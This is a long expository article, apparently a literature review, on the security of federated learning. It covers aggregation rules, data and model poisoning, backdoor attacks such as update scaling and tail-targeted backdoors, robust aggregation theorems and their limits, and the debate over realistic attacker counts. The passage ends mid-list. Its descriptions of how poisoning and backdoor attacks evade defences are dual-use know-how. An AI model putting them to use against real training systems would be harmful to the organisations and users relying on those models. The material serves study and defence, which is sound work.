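# Security research in federated learning: why it is still immature and which questions remain open

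## How federated learning works and what "immature" means for its security

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. A keyboard maker can use it to improve word suggestions without collecting what its customers type, and a group of hospitals can train a model on scans that they may not share. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a coordinating server only an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). The server combines the updates into an improved model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, after the "loose federation" of devices that trains the model.

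Federated learning protects clients' data by keeping it from the organiser, so the organiser cannot check what clients do with it. A client may send updates that damage the model, and someone who sees the updates may work out what data produced them. Researchers often treat the first problem as security and the second as privacy, though many design choices affect both. They also often call research on both problems immature. Whether that is fair depends on what they mean by "immature" and on how the training works.

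### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, usually hundreds or thousands of them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey that grew out of a workshop at Google, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a program for training it.
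3. Each client trains the model on its own data. Starting from the parameters it received, it takes a series of small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on a batch of local examples.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them. It may drop the slowest clients once enough others have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

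The formula by which the server combines updates is the aggregation rule. The usual rule is a weighted average, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give in a form equivalent to this:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\Delta_{i,t}, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} n_j}$$

Here $G_{t-1}$ and $G_t$ are the shared model's parameters before and after round $t$. The server combines updates from $K$ clients, indexed by $i$ and $j$. Client $i$ holds $n_i$ training examples, and its update $\Delta_{i,t}$ is its parameters after local training minus $G_{t-1}$. The server gives this update weight $w_i$. Because the weights add up to one, averaging the updates gives the same result as averaging the clients' locally trained models. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of models and called it Federated Averaging.

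The rule is fragile because it doesn't limit what a client may send. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and for one parameter they send +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. The parameter moves by 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.06, or −0.01. If the smallest client sends +10 instead, the parameter moves by +0.97. A client with a tenth of the weight can therefore put the parameter wherever it likes if it can roughly guess what the others will send. It doesn't need to have trained anything, and it could also overstate $n_i$, because the server never sees the examples. Researchers have proposed many robust aggregation rules, which give less influence to outlying updates.

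### Phones and hospitals

Federated learning covers two settings, which differ enough that a security result for one may have little relevance to the other. Cross-device training uses very large numbers of consumer devices, while cross-silo training joins a small number of organisations, such as banks or hospitals. The figures below are typical values from Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
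|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most or all |
| Availability | A fraction at any time; 5% or more of those selected fail or drop out | Nearly all, nearly always |
| Identity | The server keeps no client identifiers | Each client has a name or address |
| Participation | Probably once per training task | Potentially every round |

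Training a model on phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with between 100,000 and 10 million devices contributing. One corrupt phone among that many may not matter, but one corrupt hospital among ten could ruin the model, as Avent and colleagues point out in more general terms, although the other nine at least know who their partners are. An attacker who wants influence over a cross-device system has to control many devices or mount a sybil attack, in which one party poses as many clients.

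The settings also differ in heterogeneity, which is how much clients vary in data, computing power or connection. People type different things, own different phones and go offline at different hours. Hospitals have different scanners and patients. Because of this variation, an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client that differs from the others.

### Attackers and their methods

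*Vulnerabilities in Federated Learning* (Bouacida and Mohapatra, 2021) classifies attackers as clients, servers or outsiders. A malicious client controls its data, its local training and the update it sends, and can change any of these from one round to the next. A malicious server can read clients' updates unless cryptography hides them, and can tamper with how it combines them. The milder honest-but-curious server follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the messages. Outsiders may intercept traffic or probe the finished model as users. Clients can also collude with one another or with the server.

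Attacks on the model itself are called poisoning and take two forms. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, for example by swapping labels, and then lets the training program run as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly. Data poisoning also changes the update, so Avent and colleagues treat it as a special case of model poisoning. They suspected that model poisoning is strictly stronger but knew of no proof. The distinction matters in practice because corrupting data may require much less access than rewriting a device's software, so an attacker might manage it on more clients.

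Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a backdoor attack makes the model respond wrongly to chosen inputs without changing its other responses. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds, either in every picture or only when a small visual mark is present. A backdoor attack is harder to notice because overall accuracy hardly changes. The worst case for a defence is a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, through fault or malice.

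An attacker can learn about clients' data without interfering with training. McMahan and colleagues noted this problem in 2016. If a simple language model takes a list of the words in a message as input, the non-zero entries in the update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. The data is harder to recover when a larger network combines many examples in one update, but McMahan and colleagues warned that attacks were still possible.

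Any claim about these attacks assumes a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim that a defence works has no definite meaning. The hardest fair test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs knowing the defence.

### Protections for the clients

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server see only the combined update from all clients. In one common design, each client adds random numbers to its update so that it looks like noise, and the numbers are chosen to cancel when the server adds the updates together. This protects clients from a server that might try to inspect their individual updates, but it doesn't protect the model from a bad client and makes that client harder to find.

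The total can still give something away, and so can the finished model. Differential privacy addresses this with a mathematical limit on how much a released result can depend on one person or record. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies it if, for every set of possible outcomes $S$ and every pair of data collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one client's records,

$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

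where $P$ denotes probability and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that set the strength of the limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one client's joining can make no outcome more than about 11% likelier. Designers usually achieve this by capping the size of each update and adding random noise. If the server adds the noise, the clients have to trust it to do so. If each client adds its own, they need no such trust, but the model tends to suffer. A weaker version of the definition lets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record only, which protects a single message rather than everything a person has written.

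### What the organiser gives up

An organiser who trains a model centrally can search the data for mislabelled examples, discard a suspicious source and retrain, or keep a clean sample for comparison. Even if the dataset is too large to read in full, they can inspect any part of it. A federated server cannot inspect its participants' data. Avent and colleagues reviewed the backdoor defences available when they wrote and found that these required careful examination of the training data, a held-out sample of similar data, or full control of the training process. A federated server may have none of these. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) likewise concludes that ordinary security monitoring in its field is much less effective when the server cannot access the raw data. Bouacida and Mohapatra observe that honest mistakes also become harder to find, because an engineer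 cannot open the data to trace a bug.

Differences between clients' data make this worse, because honest updates then also differ from one another and a false one may not stand out. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists these data differences among the factors that aggravate the method's vulnerabilities.

Federated learning also changes the attacker's position. Bouacida and Mohapatra argue that someone who poisons the data in centralised training typically supplies it once, before training begins, and can't adjust it afterwards. A malicious federated client receives the current model, so it can see the effect of its earlier updates and adjust the next one. It also controls the whole training process for a few participants, whereas a traditional attacker might control a large share of the data but none of the training. The difference is real, but Bouacida and Mohapatra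 state it too broadly when they describe a malicious client as participating continuously, since a phone will probably take part only once, based on Avent and colleagues' figures. Repeated attack is a serious possibility in cross-silo training, but in cross-device training it is mainly possible for someone who controls a large number of devices.

In federated learning, the server and the clients also have reason to distrust each other. In centralised training, the organiser worries about its data suppliers, who have already handed over their data and have little left to protect during training. Federated clients have chosen to keep their data, so they have reason to worry about the server. Each side therefore wants to check the other while exposing as little of itself as possible, and a measure that reassures the clients can prevent the server from checking them.

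Federated learning is also harder for researchers to reproduce than centralised training. Avent and colleagues concede that most people who study it will never run a production system or have access to millions of real devices. Instead, these researchers simulate all the clients on one machine and divide a public data set among them. Someone who studies poisoning in centralised training can reproduce the basic situation on a small scale with a data set and a training program. To simulate federated learning, researchers must also make assumptions about how the clients differ, when they drop out and how many are corrupt. The results may depend on those assumptions.

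### What authors have meant by "immature"

The simplest meaning of "immature" is young. *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's history of machine-learning security, dates the first work in that field to 2004 and a dedicated workshop at a major conference to 2007. Federated learning followed about twelve years after that first work, in a paper that McMahan and colleagues circulated in 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017. Research on its security could borrow from the older field and from cryptographers who had worked on computing with encrypted data since the early 1980s. It was fair to call federated learning young in 2019, but by 2026 it was ten years old, as old as machine-learning security had been in 2014, and its age had become a weaker explanation for the immaturity of its security research.

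Most explicit statements that federated learning is immature come from surveys, and most are asserted without evidence. Mothukuri, Parizi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on security and privacy of federated learning*, wrote that the field was "in its infancy" and had not gained much trust, mainly because its security and privacy implications were unknown. In the same year, Bouacida and Mohapatra contrasted it with traditional machine learning, whose security they considered widely examined. Mathews and Assefa (2022), in *Federated Learning: Balancing the Thin Line Between Data Intelligence and Privacy*, repeated the phrase about infancy to introduce a list of challenges, but offered no measurement to support it. Shirvani, Ghasemshirazi and Beigzadeh (2024), in *Federated Learning: Attacks, Defenses, Opportunities, and Challenges*, called the method "still immature" in a passage that follows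 Mothukuri and colleagues almost clause by clause, so the four surveys should not be counted as four independent findings.

Shirvani and colleagues also blame the method's vulnerability on a lack of study. This is hard to accept, because the weaknesses described above follow from the design and would exist however many people studied them. Research was also not scarce by then. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Yang, Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites the "extensive security research" on federated learning as the reason for another survey.

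For more recent authors, "immature" describes the quality of the evidence. This is a more serious criticism, and the problem could persist despite decades of further papers. Chen and colleagues accept that the literature on poisoning is large, but object that much of it assumes attackers who take part more often than real ones could, clients who are too alike, and measures of success that ignore an attack's instability and side effects. They conclude that the security of working systems "remains poorly understood". They support this with experiments, but these are also simulations and cover only poisoning. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, complain that studies differ so much in their data sets, attack settings and metrics that readers cannot easily compare methods.

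### Six criteria

Calling federated learning security immature also compares it with centralised training, which has security problems of its own. Avent and colleagues note that many proposed defences against manipulated inputs, a problem researchers first studied in centralised models, turned out to offer only superficial security. "Mature" can therefore mean that researchers have ways of finding out which results to rely on and that operators use those results, but it cannot mean that the security problems are solved. Six criteria make this definition specific enough to test against evidence.

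1. Agreed threat models. Avent and colleagues proposed several questions to settle about any attacker: how the attack enters, whether the attacker can inspect the model, whether attackers collude, how often they take part, and whether they can change course during training. Researchers can disagree about the answers for a given system and still meet this criterion, if they state their assumptions and can say which real systems those assumptions fit.

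2. Guarantees that hold under real conditions. Proofs exist for several robust aggregation rules, but Avent and colleagues warn that learning problems often fail to meet the assumptions behind them. What counts is whether the conditions of a theorem resemble those of a system that somebody runs.

3. Evaluation against adaptive attacks. A defence that stops last year's attacks may fail as soon as an attacker reads the paper that describes it. Avent and colleagues cite work by Koh and colleagues in which many methods of cleaning poisoned data proved vulnerable in just this way.

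4. Shared benchmarks. These are common data sets, divisions of the data among clients, attack settings and measures, so that two defences can face the same test. Avent and colleagues asked for standard data sets and metrics in 2019. The complaint from Raj P V and colleagues in 2026 suggests that the field has not settled on them.

5. Adoption in deployed systems. Chen and colleagues report that most of the software platforms they examined still use simple aggregation rules. This evidence needs care, because an operator may leave out a defence that works if it costs too much or if the threat looks remote.

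6. Records of incidents. Conventional software security has public catalogues of flaws and accounts of real intrusions, which help defenders judge which threats deserve money. A comparable record for federated learning would show what attackers do, as opposed to what they could do. Its absence would be difficult to interpret. There may have been few attacks, or victims may have kept quiet, or a backdoor may sit unnoticed in a model whose training data nobody was able to inspect.

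## What proofs about robust aggregation guarantee

A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, while experiments can only cover attacks that somebody has already devised. Theorists have therefore looked for aggregation rules that let training work no matter what a limited number of hostile clients send, and they have found several. Each theorem's assumptions determine whether its guarantee holds under real conditions, which is the second criterion.

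$K$ is the number of clients in a round, $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients among them, and $\alpha = f/K$ is their share. Most of the theorems concern a simplified form of training in which each client sends one gradient per round. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's $d$ parameters, that the server uses to decide which way to move each parameter to reduce the error. Federated clients usually take many gradient steps on their own before they report to the server, so the theorems cover a setting that is similar to federated learning but not identical to it.

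### One hostile client against an average

Suppose three honest clients send the values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 for one parameter, and a malicious client sends −9. The honest values average 1.0, but all four average −1.5, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The median, which for four values is the midpoint of the middle two, is 0.9. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest is also 0.9.

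Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single client can make any fixed weighted sum equal any value it chooses. The client subtracts the others' weighted contributions from its target and divides by its own weight. If the other three clients' updates add up to 3.0, an attacker who wants an average of −1.5 sends 4 × (−1.5) − 3.0 = −9. The same calculation works for a million parameters at once. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other updates. Changing the weights doesn't help unless the server gives the attacker a weight of zero, which requires knowing who the attacker is.

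### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean as aggregation rules. For each parameter, the server either takes the median of the $K$ values it received or discards a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. If the number of hostile clients, $f$, is less than half of the total, the median always lies within the range of the honest values. So does the trimmed mean, if the server drops at least $f$ values at each end.

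Staying within that range isn't enough. Yin and colleagues point out that a server that ignores its clients and always outputs zero is perfectly robust and perfectly useless. They therefore asked how accurate a robust method can be. In their setting, each client holds $n$ examples, and all the examples come independently from the same distribution. For problems whose error is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

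$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

where "roughly" leaves out constants and logarithms. Honest gradients vary by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ because each client has only $n$ examples, and the first term is the harm that attackers can do while hiding in that variation. The second is the ordinary sampling error from $nK$ examples. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median adds a term of $1/n$, which makes little difference if each client has at least as many examples as there are clients.

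With 100 clients, 100 examples each and ten attackers, both terms are 0.01. If the system grows to 10,000 clients and a tenth are still attackers, the second term falls to 0.001 but the first stays at 0.01. Recruiting more clients therefore doesn't reduce the error attackers cause if their share stays the same. More data per client would reduce both terms.

The result of Yin and colleagues assumes limits on how much gradients vary and on how skewed or heavy-tailed their distribution is. They also give error rates for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, but claim the best possible rate only for strongly convex losses. Their most important assumption is that every client's data comes from the same distribution, which is true of few federated systems.

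### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule that judges each update as a whole. It might seem sensible to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat that rule together. One sends an extreme update that drags the average far away, and the other sends an update at the dragged average, which wins. Krum, their alternative, ignores distant updates:

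1. For each update, the server finds the $K-f-2$ other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours. The total is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

If five clients send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and −9, and the server allows for one attacker, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 0.05, 0.05, 0.13, 0.02 and 196.04, so Krum picks 1.1. The guarantee requires $K > 2f+2$, so it doesn't cover the earlier example with four clients. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, which uses more of the honest clients' work.

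Krum may still choose a hostile update. The theorem promises only that such an update will lie close to honest ones, so that on average the model moves broadly in the right direction. For this, the honest updates must be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient $g$, and they must satisfy

$$\eta(K,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

Here $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from the gradient $g$, $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of $g$, and $\eta$ is a factor that grows with the number of clients and attackers. For 20 clients of whom four are hostile, $\eta$ is about 9.5, so the typical distance must be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. Clients can reduce this distance by using more examples per step. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches its goal, and the distance may not shrink with it, so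 the condition is likely to fail late in training.

The original proof also had a gap. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, noticed that it uses a variance bound that holds for a client fixed in advance, whereas Krum picks its client after seeing the updates. Closing the gap directly can multiply the bound by the number of updates, so they used a different argument, which works when fewer than a quarter of the inputs are hostile. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) altered Multi-Krum slightly so that it tolerates any number of attackers below half, the most that any rule can. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gave a similar version of Krum an explicit robustness constant, $6(1+f/(K-2f))$, which is 8 for 20 clients with four attackers and 33 with nine. Work on Multi-Krum continued in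 *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), and theorists have been checking and tightening one another's results, as one would expect in a mature subject.

### Norm bounding

Norm bounding keeps the average and limits what goes into it. The server sets a threshold $\tau$ for the length, or norm, of an update and shrinks any longer update to fit:

$$\Delta_i \;\longrightarrow\; \Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

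With a threshold of $\tau = 1.5$, the −9 in the first example becomes −1.5 and the average becomes 0.375, which is too small but has the right sign. If all clients have equal weight, $f$ attackers can contribute at most $f\tau/K$ to the average in one round. This bound holds however much the honest clients differ.

Limiting how far each update can move the model gives only a weak guarantee, because attackers can push by the permitted amount in the same direction every round. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) credits this defence to Sun and colleagues (2019). It describes how an attacker who knows the limit can train a backdoored model and repeatedly pull it back within the permitted distance.

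Centred clipping refines ordinary clipping by measuring each update from a guess at the honest average instead of from zero. Karimireddy and colleagues report a proof that it works when up to a tenth of clients are hostile, provided the clipping threshold $\tau$ matches the spread of the honest updates. The server doesn't know that spread because it doesn't know which clients are honest. They call choosing $\tau$ automatically an important open question.

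### Honest clients who differ

The median and Krum protect the model by favouring updates that resemble one another. This can exclude an honest client's update even when there is no attacker. Suppose four honest clients send 0, 0, 0 and 10. The average is 2.5, which reflects all four updates. The median and the trimmed mean are both 0, so the fourth client's update has no effect. If that client is the only hospital that treats a certain disease, the model will not learn to recognise it.

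Karimireddy and colleagues give a starker case, in which about half the clients send +1 and the rest send −1. The right answer is close to zero, but Krum and the median each return +1 or −1. They found the same failure in a simulation with no attackers, where a model trained with the median recognised about 80% of handwritten digits, compared with nearly 99% for one trained with plain averaging. In their mimic attack, every hostile client copies the same honest client. The server can't filter out the copies because they are identical to an honest update, so the model drifts towards the copied client.

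Their remedy is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. The averages vary less than single updates do, so the rule is less likely to discard a minority's updates. With buckets of two, the updates 0, 0, 0 and 10 become 0 and 5, whose median is 2.5, the true average. But the updates 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and a hostile −9 give a median of −1.5, the same as the plain average, because one hostile client in four has become one hostile bucket in two. Bucketing reduces the variation among honest inputs by a factor equal to the bucket size and can raise the hostile share by the same factor, so it works only when the robust rule can tolerate that larger share.

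### A limit that no rule can beat

Karimireddy and colleagues then proved that some of this damage is unavoidable. Let $\zeta^2$ be a limit on heterogeneity, measured as the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the average of all the honest gradients. For any training method, there are clients on which it does at least this badly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat{x}) - F^{*}\big] \ \ge\ C\,\frac{\alpha\,\zeta^{2}}{\mu}$$

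$F$ is the honest clients' average error, $\hat{x}$ is the model the method returns, and $F^{*}$ is the lowest possible error. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the method, $\mu$ describes how sharply $F$ curves, and $C$ is a positive constant.

The four clients who sent 0, 0, 0 and 10 show why. Suppose the model has one parameter and each number is the value that best suits that client's data. If all four clients are honest, the best value for the group is 2.5. If the fourth is an attacker who only pretends to hold such data, the best value for the three honest clients is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer. That answer can be right in at most one case, and a compromise such as 1.25 is wrong in both.

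In the general proof, most clients have the error $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2$ and a share $\alpha$ of them have the error $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2 - \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}x$. The best parameter value is $\zeta\sqrt{\alpha}/\mu$ if the unusual clients are honest and 0 if they are hostile. Any answer misses one of these values by at least half the distance between them, which raises the error above its minimum by at least $\alpha\zeta^2/(8\mu)$. (Karimireddy and colleagues print 4 where the calculation gives 8, a slip that doesn't affect the form of the result.) More rounds, more computing power or a better rule cannot help, because the messages contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases. Information from elsewhere could help. Karimireddy and colleagues cite methods that overcome differences between clients when the server has the whole training set, but a federated server doesn't have it.

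Robust rules with bucketing come within a constant factor of this limit, which leaves little room for better rules for the same problem. Karimireddy and colleagues propose changing the problem by using a model with enough parameters that it may be able to fit every honest client's data at once. If it can, the honest gradients all shrink to zero at the same point, attackers stand out more as training goes on, and the model can reach the true optimum. The theorem requires the typical gap between an honest client's gradient and the average gradient to be at most $B$ times the length of the average, with $B^2 < 1/(60c\alpha)$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With a tenth of clients hostile, $B$ must be below about 0.4 if $c$ is 1, and lower still if $c$ is larger. Karimireddy and colleagues don't consider this condition very restrictive, because any excess disagreement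 can be counted towards $\zeta^2$ instead, but that brings back the error that the theorem was meant to remove.

The lower bound applies to data poisoning as well as model poisoning. The hostile clients in the proof follow the procedure as an honest client would if it held certain data, so an attacker who could only falsify data could do the same.

Assuming that attackers can only poison data might still make other guarantees stronger, since a data poisoner can send only those updates that some set of data would produce. A theory that used this restriction would be valuable for phones whose software is intact, but the theorems described here all allow attackers to send anything. An attacker who can only poison data may still be powerful. *Byzantine Machine Learning* cites a 2025 paper by Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi titled *Inverting gradient attacks makes powerful data poisoning*.

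### Models with many parameters

As models grow, distance becomes a poor way to identify hostile updates. Suppose that honest updates to a model with $d$ parameters vary independently around their average, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each parameter. Two honest updates then typically lie $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. A hostile client can submit the honest average with one parameter shifted by $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and its update will be no further from the honest updates than they are from one another. In a model with a million parameters, that shift is 1,000 standard deviations. El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2018, and *A Little Is Enough* (2019) notes that changing a single parameter in this way can make the model useless.

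*FedGraM* (2025) describes their remedy, Bulyan, as having two steps. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to collect a set of plausible updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages only the values closest to the set's median, which removes extreme values in individual parameters. Bulyan needs more honest clients than Krum does. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states the requirement as $K \ge 4f+3$, which allows 24 attackers among 100 clients, where Krum allows 48. In the same paper, Bulyan has the same noise condition as Krum, so honest updates still have to lie close to the true gradient.

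When a rule treats each parameter separately, small errors in each one add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules when the only assumption is a limit, $\sigma^2$, on how much honest gradients vary in any direction. The median and trimmed mean can then err by about $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha d}$, while the best methods err by about $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$. With a million parameters, the first error is 1,000 times the second. This doesn't contradict Yin and colleagues, who made stronger assumptions and acknowledged that their headline rates left out the dependence on $d$.

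The penalty may be smaller in practice than the bounds suggest. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as good for small models. Karimireddy and colleagues, whose own bound for the median also grows with $d$, suspect that this growth comes partly from how they measure variation. Better estimators can require a lot of computation. Karimireddy and colleagues reject one family of them for large models because its running time grows at least with the square of $d$, or about a trillion operations for a million parameters. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) still lists growth of error with $d$ as a common problem of earlier methods and proposes a way around it.

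### Why backdoors are hard to rule out

Wang and colleagues connected backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained model answer wrongly. Suppose an attacker wants a model to label one airline's planes as trucks, and a slight alteration to each picture would already cause this. The attacker looks for a change to one layer's weights that leaves the layer's output unchanged for ordinary pictures. For the chosen pictures, the change must produce the output that the altered versions would have produced. The later layers then label the unaltered planes as trucks.

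These requirements are a set of linear equations. They have a solution if the layer's inputs for the different examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The necessary change is also small if the alterations are small:

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon\,\sqrt{N_b}}{\rho}$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are the layer's weights before and after, $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the alterations, $N_b$ is the number of backdoor examples, and $\rho$ measures how far the inputs are from being dependent. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending a model against backdoors is at least as hard as defending it against adversarial examples, which they call a major open problem.

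The paper's conclusion is broader than its theorem. The theorem assumes independence, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples, and one of the paper's image experiments used 50,000 training images. The theorem also shows only that a backdoored model exists, and an attacker still has to steer training towards it through the aggregation rule.

Wang and colleagues' two results on detection have similar limits. One shows that even a defender who has the trained network and a perfect reference for its outputs faces an NP-hard problem in deciding whether the two ever disagree. A method that was fast in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof converts a logical puzzle into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless the puzzle has a solution, so comparing this network with one that always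 outputs zero solves the puzzle. The result concerns the worst case, and a model produced by ordinary training may be much easier to check.

The other result concerns searches for backdoors that follow gradients. Wang and colleagues construct two networks, one that outputs zero everywhere and one that outputs zero except in a small region of inputs. Outside that region the networks have identical outputs and gradients, so a search has no gradient to follow. The construction fails as printed because the region consists of inputs whose values average at least one half, and a uniformly random input falls there half the time. Raising the threshold to three quarters repairs it. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, the chance that a uniformly random input lands in the region is then below one in $10^{42}$. Real pictures are not uniformly random, so the result shows that a backdoor can be this well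 hidden, but not how often one would be.

Certified defences instead typically guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer to a particular input. *BackFed* (2025), a set of benchmarks for backdoor attacks, cites two federated defences that are presented as provable: CRFL (2021), described in its title as "certifiably robust", and FLIP (2023), described in its title as a "provable defense framework". Even a correct certificate doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds the limit or uses an input that nobody certified, and the answer it protects may be wrong.

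### What the theorems take as given

Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all require the server to decide in advance how many attackers to allow for. The guarantee no longer holds if that number is too low, but setting it too high discards honest clients' updates and may exclude more contributions from minority groups. The right number can't be derived mathematically because it depends on how easily someone can register false clients, infect phones or bribe staff.

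Random selection makes it harder to choose how many values to trim. Suppose that a tenth of a very large population of phones is hostile and the server picks 100 at random each round. A trimmed mean that drops ten values at each end will face more than ten attackers in about four rounds out of ten. Dropping 20 at each end reduces the share of rounds with too many attackers to less than one in 1,000, but discards 40% of the values.

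The guarantees can also depend on clients taking part repeatedly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence for a method that requires each client to send a running average of its gradients from round to round, and they assume that the set of attackers never changes. These conditions suit cross-silo training among hospitals that take part in every round much better than cross-device training on phones that may take part once. But hospitals' patients and scanners may differ a great deal, so the theorems' assumption of similar data fits cross-silo training poorly. A group of ten hospitals can also allow for at most three attackers under Krum and one under Bulyan.

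Even when every condition holds, convergence doesn't rule out a backdoor, because convergence theorems concern the average error on honest clients' data. If one input in 100,000 triggers a backdoor, getting every such input wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. If no honest client holds such an input, the error on their data doesn't change at all. The backdoored model that Wang and colleagues construct gives the same outputs as the original on every ordinary example, so if the original has the lowest possible error on those examples, the backdoored model does too. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they study overall accuracy and that targeted backdoors remain an open problem. Their method of avoiding the lower bound may make backdoors easier to plant, because it relies on a model large enough to fit every honest client, and such a model can more easily fit an attacker's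 examples too.

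## Simulated poisoning and the dispute over realistic attackers

Theorems about robust aggregation bound the damage that a given number of attackers could do, but they don't predict how much damage attackers would do in a working system. Researchers have mostly estimated that by simulation, making some clients hostile and measuring how well the resulting model works. By 2021 many of them regarded federated learning as easy to poison. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that these experiments assumed far more attackers than a real system would face. Researchers have since argued about how many clients an attacker could control and how the attacker would gain that control.

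### Attacks and defences up to 2021

Bagdasaryan and colleagues started the exchange with *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, which circulated from 2018 and appeared at a conference in 2020. Their attacker trains a backdoored model and enlarges its update enough that averaging can't dilute it. With 50 equally weighted updates, for example, the attacker multiplies its own by 50. Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the average comes close to the attacker's model. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in a model that predicts the next word.

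An update 50 times the normal length is easy to notice. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun and colleagues replied that a server could counter the attack with norm bounding, which limits the length of each update. A year later, Wang and colleagues responded with *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, in which the attacker stays within that limit and targets inputs that honest clients rarely hold.

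Other researchers were working on untargeted attacks against rules that discard outliers. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), the attackers estimate the average and spread of honest updates, then all send a value slightly to one side of that average. Suppose the honest values for one parameter average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and every attacker sends 0.7. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about 7% of honest clients send a lower value, so 0.7 doesn't look like an outlier. The attackers can still shift the combined result because their values all fall on the same side of the average, while honest values fall on both sides.

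Fang and colleagues (2020) tailored the attack to the aggregation rule. Their attacker works out which way honest clients would move each parameter, pushes the opposite way, and searches for a size of push that the rule will accept. In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tailored the direction to the data and searched for the largest push that the rule would accept. Their Min-Max attack, designed for an attacker who doesn't know the rule, keeps the false update no further from any honest update than the largest distance between two honest updates.

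Shejwalkar and colleagues rate each of these untargeted attacks as stronger than the one before. But they found that the experiments behind the attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, made 20% to 50% of them hostile, and had every client take part in every round. Many of the attacks also require the attacker to see honest clients' updates.

### Which attackers are practical

*Back to the Drawing Board* has four authors, two of whom worked at Google. Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this is absurd, and try to describe the attackers that such a system might really face.

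They consider only untargeted attacks and classify them by three choices. The attacker poisons either data or updates, either sees the shared model or doesn't, and either prepares everything in advance or adapts during training. They regard two of the eight combinations as practical:

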